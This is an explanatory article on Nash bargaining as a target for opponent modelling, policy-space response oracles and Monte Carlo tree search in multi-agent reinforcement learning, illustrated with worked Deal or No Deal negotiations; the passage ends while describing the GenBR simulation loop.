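# Nash bargaining as a target for opponent modelling and tree search in game-theoretic reinforcement learning

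## What are opponent modelling, tree search and bargaining each meant to do?

Game-theoretic reinforcement learning is the study of software agents that learn by trial and error how to act among other agents with their own aims. When those aims partly clash and partly agree, an agent can draw on opponent modelling, tree search and bargaining theory. Opponent modelling means forming a belief about how the others play. Tree search means trying out moves in simulation before making one. Bargaining theory is the part of economics and mathematics that studies which agreement the parties should reach. In *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023) combined all three in a single training method and tested the resulting agents in a negotiation game, Deal or No Deal, against each other and against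 people. A revised version, *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models* (2025), appeared at IJCAI, a large AI conference.

### A game of Deal or No Deal

Alice and Bob have to divide one book, one hat and three balls. Alice values the book at 0, the hat at 7 and each ball at 1. Bob values the book at 3, the hat at 7 and each ball at 0. Each knows only their own values. They take turns proposing a split, and either can accept the other's latest proposal instead of making a new one. Every item must go whole to one player. If they agree, each scores the total value of the items they receive. If they haven't agreed after ten turns, five each, both score 0.

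These items and values come from *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023), but they follow the rules that Li and colleagues use. The pool always holds 5 to 7 items of three kinds. The private values make the whole pool worth exactly 10 to each player, every kind of item is worth something to at least one player, and at least one kind is worth something to both. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues devised the game in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) for chat agents that haggled in ordinary English. Li and colleagues removed the conversation, so each move is either a proposal or an acceptance, and took their games from the 6,796 instances that the earlier team had published.

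In any deal, whoever gets the hat scores 7 points from it. Giving Bob the book adds 3 points to the total without lowering Alice's score, and giving Alice the balls adds another 3 without lowering Bob's. The total therefore ranges from 7 to 13 over the sixteen possible splits. Alice and Bob can create 6 points together but must compete for the other 7, which makes this a mixed-motive (or "general-sum") game. Deal or No Deal lies between zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, and common-payoff games, where everybody receives the same score.

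There are only two splits where neither player can gain without the other losing. Either Alice takes the hat and the balls and the score is 10–3, or Bob takes the hat and the book and the score is 3–10. Economists call the set of such outcomes the Pareto frontier. Social welfare, the sum of the scores, is 13 for both splits, so maximizing it doesn't determine who should get the hat.

Agents do not reliably reach either split. *Reward Design with Language Models* includes four sample negotiations over these same items, with Alice trained towards a different style in each. The "push-over" Alice took the three balls and let Bob have 10 points. The "competitive" Alice held Bob to 3 points. The "versatile" Alice scored 2 points to Bob's 7; she took the book, which was worthless to her, and Bob took one of the balls. The "stubborn" Alice and Bob both kept asking for the hat, and both scored 0.

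Part of the difficulty is that neither player can see the other's values. A player's information state is everything that player knows at a decision point. In this game, that means the pool, their own values and the proposals so far. The world state is the full situation, including the other side's values. Before Bob makes a proposal, the rules allow 21 possible sets of values for him, and Alice should play very differently against some of them. If Bob cares almost entirely about the book, for example, he would give up the hat easily. Li and colleagues estimate that the player who moves first has about 13 trillion information states across all pools, values and sequences of offers, far too many to work out an answer for each one separately.

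### Why equilibrium does not settle how to play

A player's best response is the strategy that earns them the most against the other players' given strategies. If Bob will accept any split that leaves him the book, Alice's best response is to claim everything else, for 10 points. If Bob will accept only splits that give him both the hat and the book, her best response is to take the balls, for 3. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by deviating alone.

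A stripped-down version of the hat dispute makes clear how much this leaves open. Suppose there are only two ways to play. A player who holds out insists on the hat to the end. A player who yields also starts by asking for it, but gives it up on their first or second turn, with equal chance. The book goes to Bob and the balls to Alice in any deal. If both yield, whoever gives way first loses the hat, and with a coin toss for who starts, each averages 6.5. Alice's score comes first in each cell:

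| | Bob holds out | Bob yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice holds out** | 0, 0 | 10, 3 |
| **Alice yields** | 3, 10 | 6.5, 6.5 |

Both lopsided deals are Nash equilibria, and so is a pair of mixed strategies in which each player holds out with probability 7/13. With those mixed strategies, each player averages about 4.6 points and 29% of negotiations end without a deal. The full game has worse equilibria. In one, each player refuses anything less than the entire pool, and both score 0. Neither can gain by changing course alone, because any deal the other side would accept leaves nothing.

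Having several equilibria does no harm in a two-player zero-sum game. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that such a game has a single value, which an equilibrium strategy guarantees whatever the opponent does. Alice has no such guarantee, because if she plays her part in the equilibrium she prefers and Bob plays his part in the one he prefers, both hold out and score 0. More generally, Li and colleagues say that once a game has more than two players or is not purely adversarial, no single policy performs well regardless of how the others behave.

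A correlated equilibrium partly solves this problem. It is a lottery over joint strategies in which no player gains by disobeying the lottery's recommendation. Suppose a coin decides who holds out and who yields. A player told to yield knows that the other is holding out, so yielding earns 3 points instead of none. A player told to hold out expects the other to yield, so holding out earns 10 points instead of 6.5. Both therefore obey, talks never collapse, and each player averages 6.5 points. But always letting Alice win is also a correlated equilibrium. Correlated equilibrium therefore adds good outcomes without removing the bad or lopsided ones, and players still need another rule to choose among them.

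Learning can also lead to a poor outcome in a game with only one equilibrium. *Generalized Response Objectives for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang and Wellman, 2024) uses the Traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 1 to 5. If both name 5, each receives 6. A player who undercuts to 4 receives 7 and leaves the other with 3. Undercutting by one is profitable from every shared number above 1, so the equilibrium is for both to name 1, and each receives 2. Many standard learning methods always end there, even though both players would receive three times as much at 5 and either could gain only one point by deviating from it.

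### Beliefs about the opponent, and looking ahead

An agent's best move depends on the other players' strategies, so it needs an opponent model, which is a probability distribution over the strategies they may be using. Suppose Alice starts with even odds on whether Bob will hold out or yield, and he doesn't give up the hat on his first turn. A Bob who holds out always does this, and a yielding Bob does it half the time, so by Bayes' rule the probability that he is holding out rises from one half to two thirds. A yielding Bob never refuses twice, so after a second refusal the probability is 1, and Alice may as well take the balls. In the real game she also has to infer his values from the same few proposals. This is harder, because a Bob who keeps asking for the hat may be stubborn or may not care about anything else.

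In *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models*, Li and colleagues describe the usual practice as forming a belief about opponents' strategies and then playing a best response to it. They argue that the belief is usually built from hand-written knowledge of one domain, which does not carry over to others, and that methods for approximating a best response scale badly when much of the world state is hidden.

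Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is their starting point for computing the response. It is the planning method in AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. The search grows a tree of positions joined by moves, and each simulated game adds to it in four steps:

1. Select. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising moves down the tree.
2. Expand. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, add it.
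3. Evaluate. Estimate how the game will turn out from there. In AlphaZero and in Li and colleagues' version a neural network supplies the estimate. If the game has already ended, the actual score takes its place.
4. Back up. Add the result to the running total of every move on the path, and add one to that move's count of visits.

"Promising" has an exact meaning in the first step. The search picks the move with the highest value of

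average result + *c* × prior × √(visits to the position) ÷ (visits to the move + 1),

where the prior is a second network's advance guess at how good the move is, and *c* sets how much the search favours moves it has barely tried. Suppose Alice's search has tried asking for the hat and the balls six times, with an average result of 5, and asking for the balls alone three times, with an average of 3. Give each a prior of one half and set *c* to 20, the figure Li and colleagues used when the search tracks the agent's own score. The bold request comes to about 9.3 and the modest one to 10.5, so the next simulation goes to the modest one despite its lower average. As visits accumulate the bonus shrinks and the averages take over. Li and colleagues ran 300 simulations for each decision, after which the search returns the move with the most visits.

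Unlike a chess program, Alice doesn't know the exact state she is searching from, so every simulation has to start from a guess at the world state. The distinctive part of Generative Best Response (GenBR), Li and colleagues' search method, is a neural network that learns to supply those guesses. The fourth step also involves choosing which value to pass back up the tree. This is ordinarily the agent's own payoff, but it can be any quantity computed from the final scores, such as their sum, and changing it changes which deals the search looks for.

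### Training against a pool of opponents

A belief over Bob's strategies requires a list of possible strategies. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method for growing such a list automatically. Here, a policy is a rule for acting in every information state, and an oracle is any routine that produces a best response.

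The simplest alternative is to let all the agents learn at the same time, each treating the others as part of its environment. Each agent's environment then keeps changing as the others learn, and Lanctot and colleagues found that the resulting policies overfit to the partners they had trained with. PSRO fixes the policies of all players except the one who is learning. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) shows why this helps. When the opponents are fixed, their behaviour can be treated as part of the environment's randomness, which leaves an ordinary single-agent learning problem. However, PSRO needs a separate training run for every player in every round.

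PSRO usually starts from a single random policy per player, but consider a round in which Alice and Bob already have two each, holding out and yielding.

The program first plays every pair of policies against each other many times and averages the scores. Li and colleagues used 200 simulated games for each pairing in Deal or No Deal. The resulting payoff table is the empirical game. In practice its entries are averages over many pools and private values, but this example uses the two-by-two table above.

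Next, a rule called the meta-strategy solver turns the table into a mixture of policies, which is the target for training. A solver that looks for Nash equilibria might return "Alice holds out, Bob yields". A uniform solver gives every policy equal weight, whatever its scores.

Each player then trains a new policy against the target. Under the uniform solver, Alice meets a Bob who holds out in half her training games and yields in the other half. Holding out earns her 5 points on average and yielding earns 4.75. Reinforcement learning may find a better policy, called probing, in which she holds out until Bob has had two turns and gives up the hat only if he has not yielded by then. Probing earns 10 against the Bob who yields and 3 against the Bob who holds out. Its average of 6.5 is the highest any policy can earn against this mixture.

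Finally, the algorithm adds the new policies to the pool. Each side now has three policies, so the table has nine cells. Five of them are empty, and the next round begins by filling them in.

The outcome depends heavily on the solver. If it had returned "Alice holds out, Bob yields", each side would already have been playing a best response. Training would have had nothing to improve, and the loop could have stopped with a 10–3 deal in Alice's favour and no probing policy in the pool. Lanctot and colleagues warned of this kind of overfitting to one equilibrium in general-sum games, and addressed it by guaranteeing every policy in the pool a minimum share of the target. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) also reports ample evidence that a Nash equilibrium is not always the best target to train against. Training can also influence which equilibrium emerges.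 In *Explicit Exploration for High-Welfare Equilibria in Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Gu and Wellman (2025) steered new policies towards behaviour that had produced high total scores. In a bargaining game and a social dilemma, this tended to reach equilibria with higher social welfare than ordinary PSRO did.

Researchers usually track the loop's progress with NashConv, the sum of what each player could gain by deviating to a best response. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium. When Alice and Bob both hold out, each could gain 3 points by yielding, so NashConv is 6. Measured NashConv is too low if the search misses the best deviations. For example, when both players use the uniform mixture, each earns 4.875. If only the two original policies are considered as deviations, neither player can gain more than an eighth of a point, and the mixture looks almost stable. If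 probing is also considered, each could gain 1.625. Bighashdel and colleagues note that, for this reason, any measured regret is a lower bound in large games, where exact best responses are infeasible to compute. NashConv also doesn't measure how good an equilibrium is for the players. It is zero for the 10–3 deal, the 3–10 deal, and the deadlock in which both players demand everything.

### Whom to train against, and what to maximise

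The designer of such a system chooses both the target, which is the mixture of opponents a new policy trains against, and what the policy is trained to maximise against them, which Wang and Wellman call the response objective. In standard PSRO, the response objective is the learner's own payoff.

Alice's options show that the target determines which opponents she prepares for, while the objective determines which results count as good. When she maximises her own payoff, she does best by holding out against a Bob who always yields, but has to yield to a Bob who always holds out. When the target is the even mixture, her best choice depends on the objective. Probing is the unique best of the three options if she maximises her own payoff. If she maximises the sum of both scores, yielding and probing tie at 13, because both always end in a deal that wastes nothing, and holding out falls to 6.5,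 because it ends in no deal half the time.

Li and colleagues used Nash bargaining in two places. They built solvers on the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the feasible outcome with the largest product of the players' gains over having no deal. They also had the tree search back up that product instead of the agent's own score. Wang and Wellman, and Bighashdel and colleagues in their survey, observe that changing what the search backs up amounts to changing the response objective. An agent can have either feature without the other, so a good result from an agent that "uses Nash bargaining" does not by itself show which feature was responsible.

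### Exploit or bargain?

Suppose Alice has become confident that Bob will yield. Her best response is to hold out and collect 10 points while he collects 3. Agreeing to a fair coin toss over the hat would lower her average score by 3.5 points. Opponent modelling is usually meant to find opportunities like this, and if Alice cares only about her own score and her model is right, it is hard to fault her for holding out.

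But Bob can reason in the same way. Suppose each player must choose between the two original policies and thinks the other is equally likely to follow either one. Each works out that holding out is worth 5 points on average and yielding 4.75, so both hold out and both score 0. Each chose correctly given what they believed, yet they would have averaged 6.5 points apiece if they had agreed on the coin toss. A cleverer policy such as probing reduces the problem when there is time to watch the other side, but only if the other side behaves like something in the pool, and a person may do something that no policy in the pool does. Li and colleagues also warn that their own method could produce exploitative behaviour in negotiation that the user never intended. These problems raise the question of whether an agent that models its opponent should exploit that opponent or bargain.

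## What is the Nash bargaining solution?

Adding Alice's and Bob's scores could not settle their dispute over the hat, because the 10–3 and 3–10 deals both total 13. The Nash bargaining solution multiplies the scores instead. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) proposed it as the answer to an old question in economics, which is how much each of two people should expect to get when they can gain by cooperating in more than one way. Nash equilibrium, named after the same mathematician, is a property of strategies, whereas the bargaining solution is an outcome, picked by a rule that does not depend on the moves the parties might make to reach it.

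### The rule

The rule needs two inputs. The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs that some agreement would give the two parties. The disagreement point, written *d* = (*d*₁, *d*₂), holds the payoffs they receive if they fail to agree. Among the feasible payoffs that leave neither party below its disagreement payoff, the rule selects the pair (*u*₁, *u*₂) with the largest value of

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂).

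This is the Nash product, and with more than two parties it has one factor for each. The condition that nobody falls below *d* is needed because two losses multiply to a positive number. Without it, an outcome that leaves both sides worse off than no deal could maximise the product.

Nash counted agreements to draw lots as feasible. In the earlier game, Alice and Bob could toss a coin for the hat, and each would then expect 6.5 points. The product of their expected points is 42.25, compared with 30 for either deal on its own, so the coin toss is the Nash bargaining solution. Each player's points are averaged before multiplying; averaging the products of the two deals would give only 30. Without the coin toss, the two deals tie and the rule selects both. Lotteries prevent such ties by making the feasible set convex, which means it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.

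Nash intended his solution to predict what two people would agree to if they were highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, describes a second interpretation, in which the solution is a recommended settlement, like one an arbitrator would propose. A programmer who has an agent try to maximize the Nash product is mostly relying on the second interpretation, since the people and programs it bargains with may not be rational and, in Deal or No Deal, cannot see its values.

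### A worked negotiation

Suppose Alice and Bob are now dividing one book, two hats and three balls. Alice values the book at 1, each hat at 3 and each ball at 1. Bob values the book at 4, the hats at 0 and each ball at 2. The whole pool is worth 10 to each, as the rules require. Of the 24 possible splits, only five are on the Pareto frontier, and Alice takes both hats in all of them. The last two columns give the Nash product under the game's real rules, where both get 0 points if the talks fail, and under an imaginary rule that gives Alice 5 points if they fail.

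| Alice takes | Alice's score | Bob's score | Product, *d* = (0, 0) | Product, *d* = (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hats | 6 | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| Both hats, one ball | 7 | 8 | 56 | 16 |
| Both hats, two balls | 8 | 6 | 48 | 18 |
| Both hats, three balls | 9 | 4 | 36 | 16 |
| Everything | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the real rules the solution is 6–10, and no lottery over the deals does better. The product depends on proportional changes in each player's gain. Moving from 7–8 to 6–10 reduces Alice's gain by a seventh and raises Bob's by a quarter, so the product rises. Giving Bob balls makes him better off at little loss to Alice, so he receives more under this rule until her proportional loss would exceed his proportional gain. Bob ends up with everything he wants and Alice with 60% of what she wants, which may not look like a fair split.

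The 6–10 outcome also has the highest total in this game, 16, but the outcome with the highest product does not always have the highest total. Nash gave an example in which Bill and Jack barter nine objects and each keeps his own if they fail to agree. In the solution, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. One of the objects Bill gives Jack is a ball worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, so the total would rise from 17 to 18 but the product would fall to 56.

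### Four axioms, and why they lead to a product

Nash derived the product from properties that a reasonable solution should have, proving that only one rule has them all. Kıbrıs's formulation has four properties.

Pareto efficiency requires the solution to lie on the Pareto frontier. This excludes every split that gives Bob a hat, because he has no use for it and Alice does.

Symmetry requires equal gains whenever swapping the two players leaves the problem unchanged. It excludes rules that always favour Alice, or always favour whoever speaks first. The first hat dispute is symmetric, so efficiency and symmetry are enough to pick the coin toss.

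Invariance to rescaling requires that multiplying one player's scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the chosen deal. Such changes leave the player's preferences the same, including preferences between lotteries. If Alice's points all triple, every product in the table triples too, so the 6–10 deal still has the largest product. Maximising the total is not invariant, because after the tripling the highest total belongs to the deal in which Alice takes the hats and all the balls.

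Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, the parties should still choose the same agreement if some of the other agreements become unavailable. Nash argued that two people who think a deal is fair among many options should be willing to bind themselves not to look outside a smaller set that contains it. This axiom excludes rules that take into account what each side might have hoped for, and it is the most disputed of the four.

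The proof that these axioms force the product is short enough to follow on the new game:

1. Divide Alice's scores by 6 and Bob's by 10. The deal with the largest product becomes (1, 1), and the others become roughly (1.17, 0.8), (1.33, 0.6), (1.5, 0.4) and (1.67, 0).
2. None of these pairs adds up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that deal and a large chance of (1, 1) would have a product above 1, and (1, 1) would not have been the maximum.
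3. Enclose the feasible set in a larger symmetric one whose edge is the line where the two scores add up to 2. By symmetry and efficiency, the solution of this larger problem is (1, 1).
4. Take the extra outcomes away again. Since (1, 1) is still available, independence makes it the solution of the smaller problem, and undoing the rescaling turns it back into 6–10.

Without the symmetry axiom, the other axioms allow a family of weighted rules that raise each player's gain to a power before multiplying. Kıbrıs interprets the powers as bargaining power. In this game, giving Alice twice Bob's weight produces an expected score of 7.33 each, so a weighted Nash solution can be an equal split, but only if the weights favour Alice.

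### Rival rules

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces one of Nash's four axioms, independence of irrelevant alternatives, with a monotonicity condition and derives a different unique solution. Under this condition, a player should not end up with less when the feasible set grows while the other player's best possible payoff stays the same.

Nash's rule breaks this condition. Suppose the only deals on offer were worth 10–0, 7–7 and 0–10. The Nash solution would be 7–7. If Alice and Bob can instead choose from all the deals in the table, they have more options and the most each can get is still 10, yet Alice's payoff drops from 7 to 6.

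The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain, and makes that fraction as high as possible. Here the largest possible gain is 10 for both, so each gets 7.33, through a lottery with a two-thirds chance of 7–8 and a one-third chance of 8–6. But this rule breaks Nash's condition. If Alice could not take the book or more than two balls, her largest possible gain would be 8, and the solution would move to about 6.8 for her and 8.5 for Bob, even though the old lottery would still be available.

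The egalitarian solution equalises the gains themselves, and a utilitarian rule maximises their total. The table below compares all four rules, with results in the original points and Alice's listed first.

| Rule | *d* = (0, 0) | *d* = (5, 0) | *d* = (0, 0), Alice's points tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 6, 10 | 8, 6 | 6, 10 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 7.33, 7.33 | 8, 6 | 7.33, 7.33 |
| Egalitarian | 7.33, 7.33 | 9, 4 | 3.33, 10 |
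| Utilitarian | 6, 10 | 6, 10 | 9, 4 |

The last column shows the effect on rules that compare one person's points directly with another's. After tripling, the egalitarian rule wastes some of the hats, because giving them to Alice would put her gain ahead of Bob's maximum of 10. Kıbrıs notes that this rule guarantees only a weaker kind of efficiency, in which no alternative makes everybody better off. But a designer may want to compare points directly in a game where both sides' points convert to money at the same rate.

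A bargaining rule can be independent of the units of utility and still depend on the players' attitudes to risk. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) divides a pie between one person whose utility is proportional to their share and a more cautious person whose utility is the square root of theirs. Nash's rule gives the cautious person a third of the pie, and Kalai–Smorodinsky gives them 38%. Garrido-Merchán presents the second rule as protecting the cautious person, but both rules give that person less than half, and Kıbrıs reports that under either rule a player generally benefits when the opponent becomes more risk-averse. The monograph also mistakenly lists Kalai–Smorodinsky as sensitive to rescaling, but the rule uses a ratio of gains, which doesn't depend on the units.

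### What a better fallback is worth

If Alice is guaranteed 5 points when talks fail, the Nash solution moves from 6 points for her and 10 for Bob to 8 for her and 6 for Bob. The pool is unchanged, and she doesn't collect the 5 points because the talks succeed. Her share rises because a deal worth 6 is now only one point better for her than no deal, so one more point doubles her gain from a deal while reducing Bob's by a fifth.

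Alice's first point of fallback has no effect, because the solution stays at the corner of the frontier where Bob already has all he wants. After that, each point of fallback raises her score by half a point and lowers Bob's by one, until Alice reaches 9. A similar improvement doesn't help Bob. If his fallback is 5 and Alice's is 0, the solution is still 6–10.

The disagreement point therefore affects the players' bargaining power, and any player who can influence it has a reason to do so. In 1953, Nash studied a game in which each player first commits to a threat, and the two threats determine *d*. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains that all equilibria of this game lead to the same agreement, but warns that the threats must be genuine commitments, which are hard to make outside a mathematical model.

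### How haggling can lead to the same split

The axioms describe an agreement without explaining why two self-interested people would reach it. Nash also wanted to derive the agreement as an equilibrium of a negotiation game. In the game he proposed, both sides announce demands simultaneously, and each gets what it demanded only if the demands are compatible. Any efficient split is an equilibrium of this game, so it has too many equilibria to single out one agreement.

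To fix this, Nash made the players slightly unsure which demands are compatible. If the fallback is worth zero to both, each player maximises their own demand times the probability that the two demands are compatible. The pair of demands *u*₁ and *u*₂ that maximises *u*₁ × *u*₂ × that probability is an equilibrium, because if one player could gain by changing only their own demand, the change would also increase this product. As the uncertainty shrinks, all the equilibria that can lead to agreement approach the Nash bargaining solution.

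Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 game looks more like ordinary haggling. Two players take turns proposing how to split a pie, with no limit on the number of turns, and each refusal multiplies the value of any later deal by a factor δ, which is less than 1. Rubinstein considered only subgame-perfect equilibria, in which players make only threats they would want to carry out. If the proposer's share is *s*, a responder who refuses becomes the proposer one turn later and gets *s* then, which is worth δ*s* now. The proposer therefore offers δ*s* and keeps the rest, so *s* = 1 − δ*s*, or *s* = 1 ÷ (1 + δ). The proposer's share is two thirds when δ is 0.5, 52.6% when it is 0.9 and 50.25% when it is 0.99. As the players become more patient, δ approaches 1, the advantage of going first shrinks toward zero, and the split approaches the equal one that Nash's rule gives.

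The result also holds when the two sides value the pie differently. Suppose Alice's standing proposal is worth *a*₁ to her and *a*₂ to Bob, and Bob's is worth *b*₁ to her and *b*₂ to him. Each side offers the other just enough to accept, so *a*₂ = δ*b*₂ and *b*₁ = δ*a*₁. The two proposals therefore have the same Nash product, *a*₁*a*₂ = *b*₁*b*₂, and as δ approaches 1 they converge to the point between them where the product is highest.

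In the game with two hats, Bob can get 10 points on his next turn by proposing 6–10. With δ at 0.9, he will accept an expected 9 points now. Alice can offer him that by proposing an even chance of 6–10 or 7–8, which leaves her an expected 6.5, the most she can keep. With δ at 0.99, she offers him 9.9 and keeps 6.05. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that the same convergence occurs when a small risk that the talks will break down, rather than impatience, pushes the players to agree.

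If one player is more patient than the other, the limit is a weighted Nash solution. When Bob's discount rate is twice Alice's, her weight is twice his, and each gets 7.33.

The haggling models also make the disagreement point more precise. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein distinguish talks that never end, talks that an outside event cuts off, and talks that a player leaves to take an offer elsewhere. If the risk of a breakdown is the main pressure to agree, and Alice gets her 5 points when one happens, the solution moves to 8–6. If she can only get the 5 points by walking out, and endless talks yield nothing, they make no difference, because she would get 6 from the deal anyway. If the outside offer were worth 7, Bob would have to match it, and they would settle at 7–8.

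These results do not carry over directly to Deal or No Deal, where talks stop after ten turns and delay carries no penalty before then. If the values were public, Alice, who moves first, could hold out for at least 9 points, because on turn ten Bob would have to accept her last proposal or get zero. The items are also indivisible, and Binmore and co-authors show that if players can split a dollar only into whole cents and are patient enough, every division becomes an equilibrium outcome. An agent that aims for the Nash product in this game is following a standard of fairness and efficiency that has little basis in the game's equilibria.

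Opponent modelling is a third way to reach the Nash solution. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution as Mutual Expected-Utility Maximization*, Nakayama (1988) gives each player a probability distribution over the other's strategies and has each maximise their own expected utility. The players' best responses then produce the Nash solution, but only if the way they form these beliefs meets three conditions.

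### Bargaining as a way of combining objectives

Multi-objective reinforcement learning trains an agent on several kinds of reward, such as speed and safety. To rank policies, the designer usually needs a scalarisation, a formula that turns several returns into one number. Garrido-Merchán describes bargaining problems in these terms, with each party's return as an objective and the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions as three scalarisations. Choosing between these solutions means choosing an axiom, and the disagreement point becomes a fallback that the designer has to specify but usually leaves implicit.

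Weighted sums are the most common scalarisation, but they can miss a balanced policy whatever the weights. Suppose three policies give returns of 10–3, 6–6 and 3–10, and lotteries between them are unavailable. No choice of weights selects 6–6, because one of the lopsided policies always has a weighted average of at least 6.5. Maximising the Nash product does select it, because 6 × 6 = 36 is greater than 10 × 3 = 30. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this argument to support a training rule that weights each objective by one divided by its margin over a reference value. These weights come from maximising the logarithm of the product, and the largest goes to whichever objective has gained least.

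That rule uses the nadir as its reference value. The nadir is usually the worst result for each objective among the efficient outcomes, and it need not be anyone's real fallback. In the game with two hats, the nadir is 6 for Alice and 0 for Bob. Using it as *d* would move the solution from 6 for Alice and 10 for Bob to an average of 8.5 for Alice and 5 for Bob.

*Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) takes *d* from a competitive equilibrium found in a first phase of training, then looks for improvements on it for every objective. The designer doesn't have to invent a fallback, but the answer depends on which equilibrium the first phase reaches. In the dispute over one hat, starting from the mixed equilibrium, where each player gets about 4.6 points, leads to the coin toss. If the first phase reaches the 10–3 equilibrium instead, no outcome is better for both players,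 so Alice keeps the hat.

The analogy is also limited because a designer with several objectives controls the whole policy, while a negotiator controls only their own actions and cannot simply select a point on the frontier.

### Four uses in learning agents

Researchers can build the Nash product into a learning agent, or into the study of one, at four different places:

1. They can use it to choose training opponents, through the meta-strategy solver in PSRO.
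2. They can make it the agent's objective, by having the tree search back up the product of the final scores.
3. They can use it to choose which agreement to propose. An agent that knows or estimates both sides' values offers the split with the largest product. With two hats in the pool, Alice would ask for both and leave Bob the rest.
4. They can use it to score outcomes, whatever the agents were trying to do. Li and colleagues multiply the average scores of the two sides and call the result the Nash bargaining score. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) argues that such scoring is overdue, because researchers have mostly put fairness into the method of finding a solution and kept performance measures designed for a single decision-maker.

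These uses sometimes multiply different numbers. Two agents that toss a coin for the hat average 6.5 points each, so their Nash bargaining score is 6.5 × 6.5 = 42.25. But every game ends 10–3 or 3–10, so a search that multiplies the final scores records 30 each time.

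## How does an agent search when it is unsure who it is playing?

To propose the split with the largest Nash product, Alice has to estimate what Bob values. She needs the same estimate if she only wants a high score for herself, and she also needs some idea of how he bargains. GenBR, the search method of Li and colleagues, draws a new guess about Bob's values and policy before each simulated continuation of the game, then plays on as if the guess were true. After 300 simulations, the move it has tried most often usually does well against the values and policies Bob is more likely to have.

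### A belief about values and policies together

Let *s* be Alice's information state, *h* the world state, π Bob's policy, and σ the mixture of policies she expects to meet. Both players see the pool and the offers, so the only hidden part of *h* is Bob's values. The mixture σ comes from the meta-strategy solver and acts as her prior. Alice needs a joint belief about *h* and π, which splits into two factors:

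Pr(*h*, π | *s*, σ) = Pr(*h* | *s*, σ) × Pr(π | *h*, σ).

The factor Pr(*h* | *s*, σ) is the probability of each set of values given what Alice has seen. GenBR learns to approximate it with a neural network called the generative model, *g*. The factor Pr(π | *h*, σ) is the probability of each policy if Bob has those values. GenBR can compute it exactly with Bayes' rule because it has a copy of every policy in the pool and can calculate how likely each one was to make Bob's offers. It multiplies each policy's prior probability by the probabilities of all those offers under that policy, then divides by the total over all policies to get a belief.

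Suppose the pool contains a firm policy and a soft one, each with a prior of 0.5. If Bob values the hat at 7, the firm policy claims the hat with probability 0.7 on each turn, and the soft policy claims it with probability 0.1. After one offer that claims the hat, the weights are 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the probability that Bob is firm is 0.35 ÷ 0.40 = 0.875. After a second such offer, the weights are 0.245 and 0.005, and the probability is 0.98.

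Those figures apply only if Bob wants the hat. Suppose Alice thinks it equally likely that he instead values the book at 7, each ball at 1 and the hat at 0. A firm Bob with these values might still claim the hat as a bluff, but less often than one who wants it.

| Bob's value for the hat | Policy | Prior | Chance of claiming the hat | Belief after one such offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Firm | 25% | 70% | 63.6% |
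| 7 | Soft | 25% | 10% | 9.1% |
| 0 | Firm | 25% | 20% | 18.2% |
| 0 | Soft | 25% | 10% | 9.1% |

One hard offer raises the probability that Bob wants the hat from 50% to 72.7%, and a well-trained generative model would draw that set of values 72.7% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of 87.5% that Bob is firm if he wants the hat, and 66.7% if he has the other set of values. The probability that he both wants the hat and is firm is therefore 0.727 × 0.875, or 63.6%, which matches the first row. Drawing the values first and the policy second thus produces each combination with the correct probability.

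GenBR could in principle compute both factors exactly by listing every world state consistent with what Alice knows and calculating how likely Bob's play was to lead to each one. Li and colleagues judge that this takes too much computation in games with a lot of hidden information, so they learn that factor instead.

### One simulation, step by step

Each time Alice has to move, GenBR repeats the following steps 300 times:

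1. Guess the world state. Draw *h* from the generative model, given *s*.
2. Guess the opponent. Draw a policy π from Pr(π | *h*, σ).
3. Treat Bob as chance. Whenever it is his turn in this simulation, draw his move from the probabilities that π assigns, as if rolling dice.
4. Choose Alice's moves. At each information state already in the tree, take the move *a* with the largest value of *W*(*s*, *a*) ÷ *N*(*s*, *a*) + *c* × *p*(*s*, *a*) × √*N*(*s*) ÷ (*N*(*s*, *a*) + 1).
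5. Cut off. On reaching an information state that isn't in the tree, add it and stop, using the value network's estimate of Alice's final score. If the game ends first, use her actual score.
6. Back up. For every move Alice made on the way, add the result to *W* and add one to *N*.

The formula in step 4, known as PUCT, is the selection rule from the introduction, with the same constant *c*. *N*(*s*, *a*) and *N*(*s*) count visits to the move and to the information state, *W* is the running total of results, and *p* is the policy network's prior. The search returns the most visited move and each move's share of the visits.

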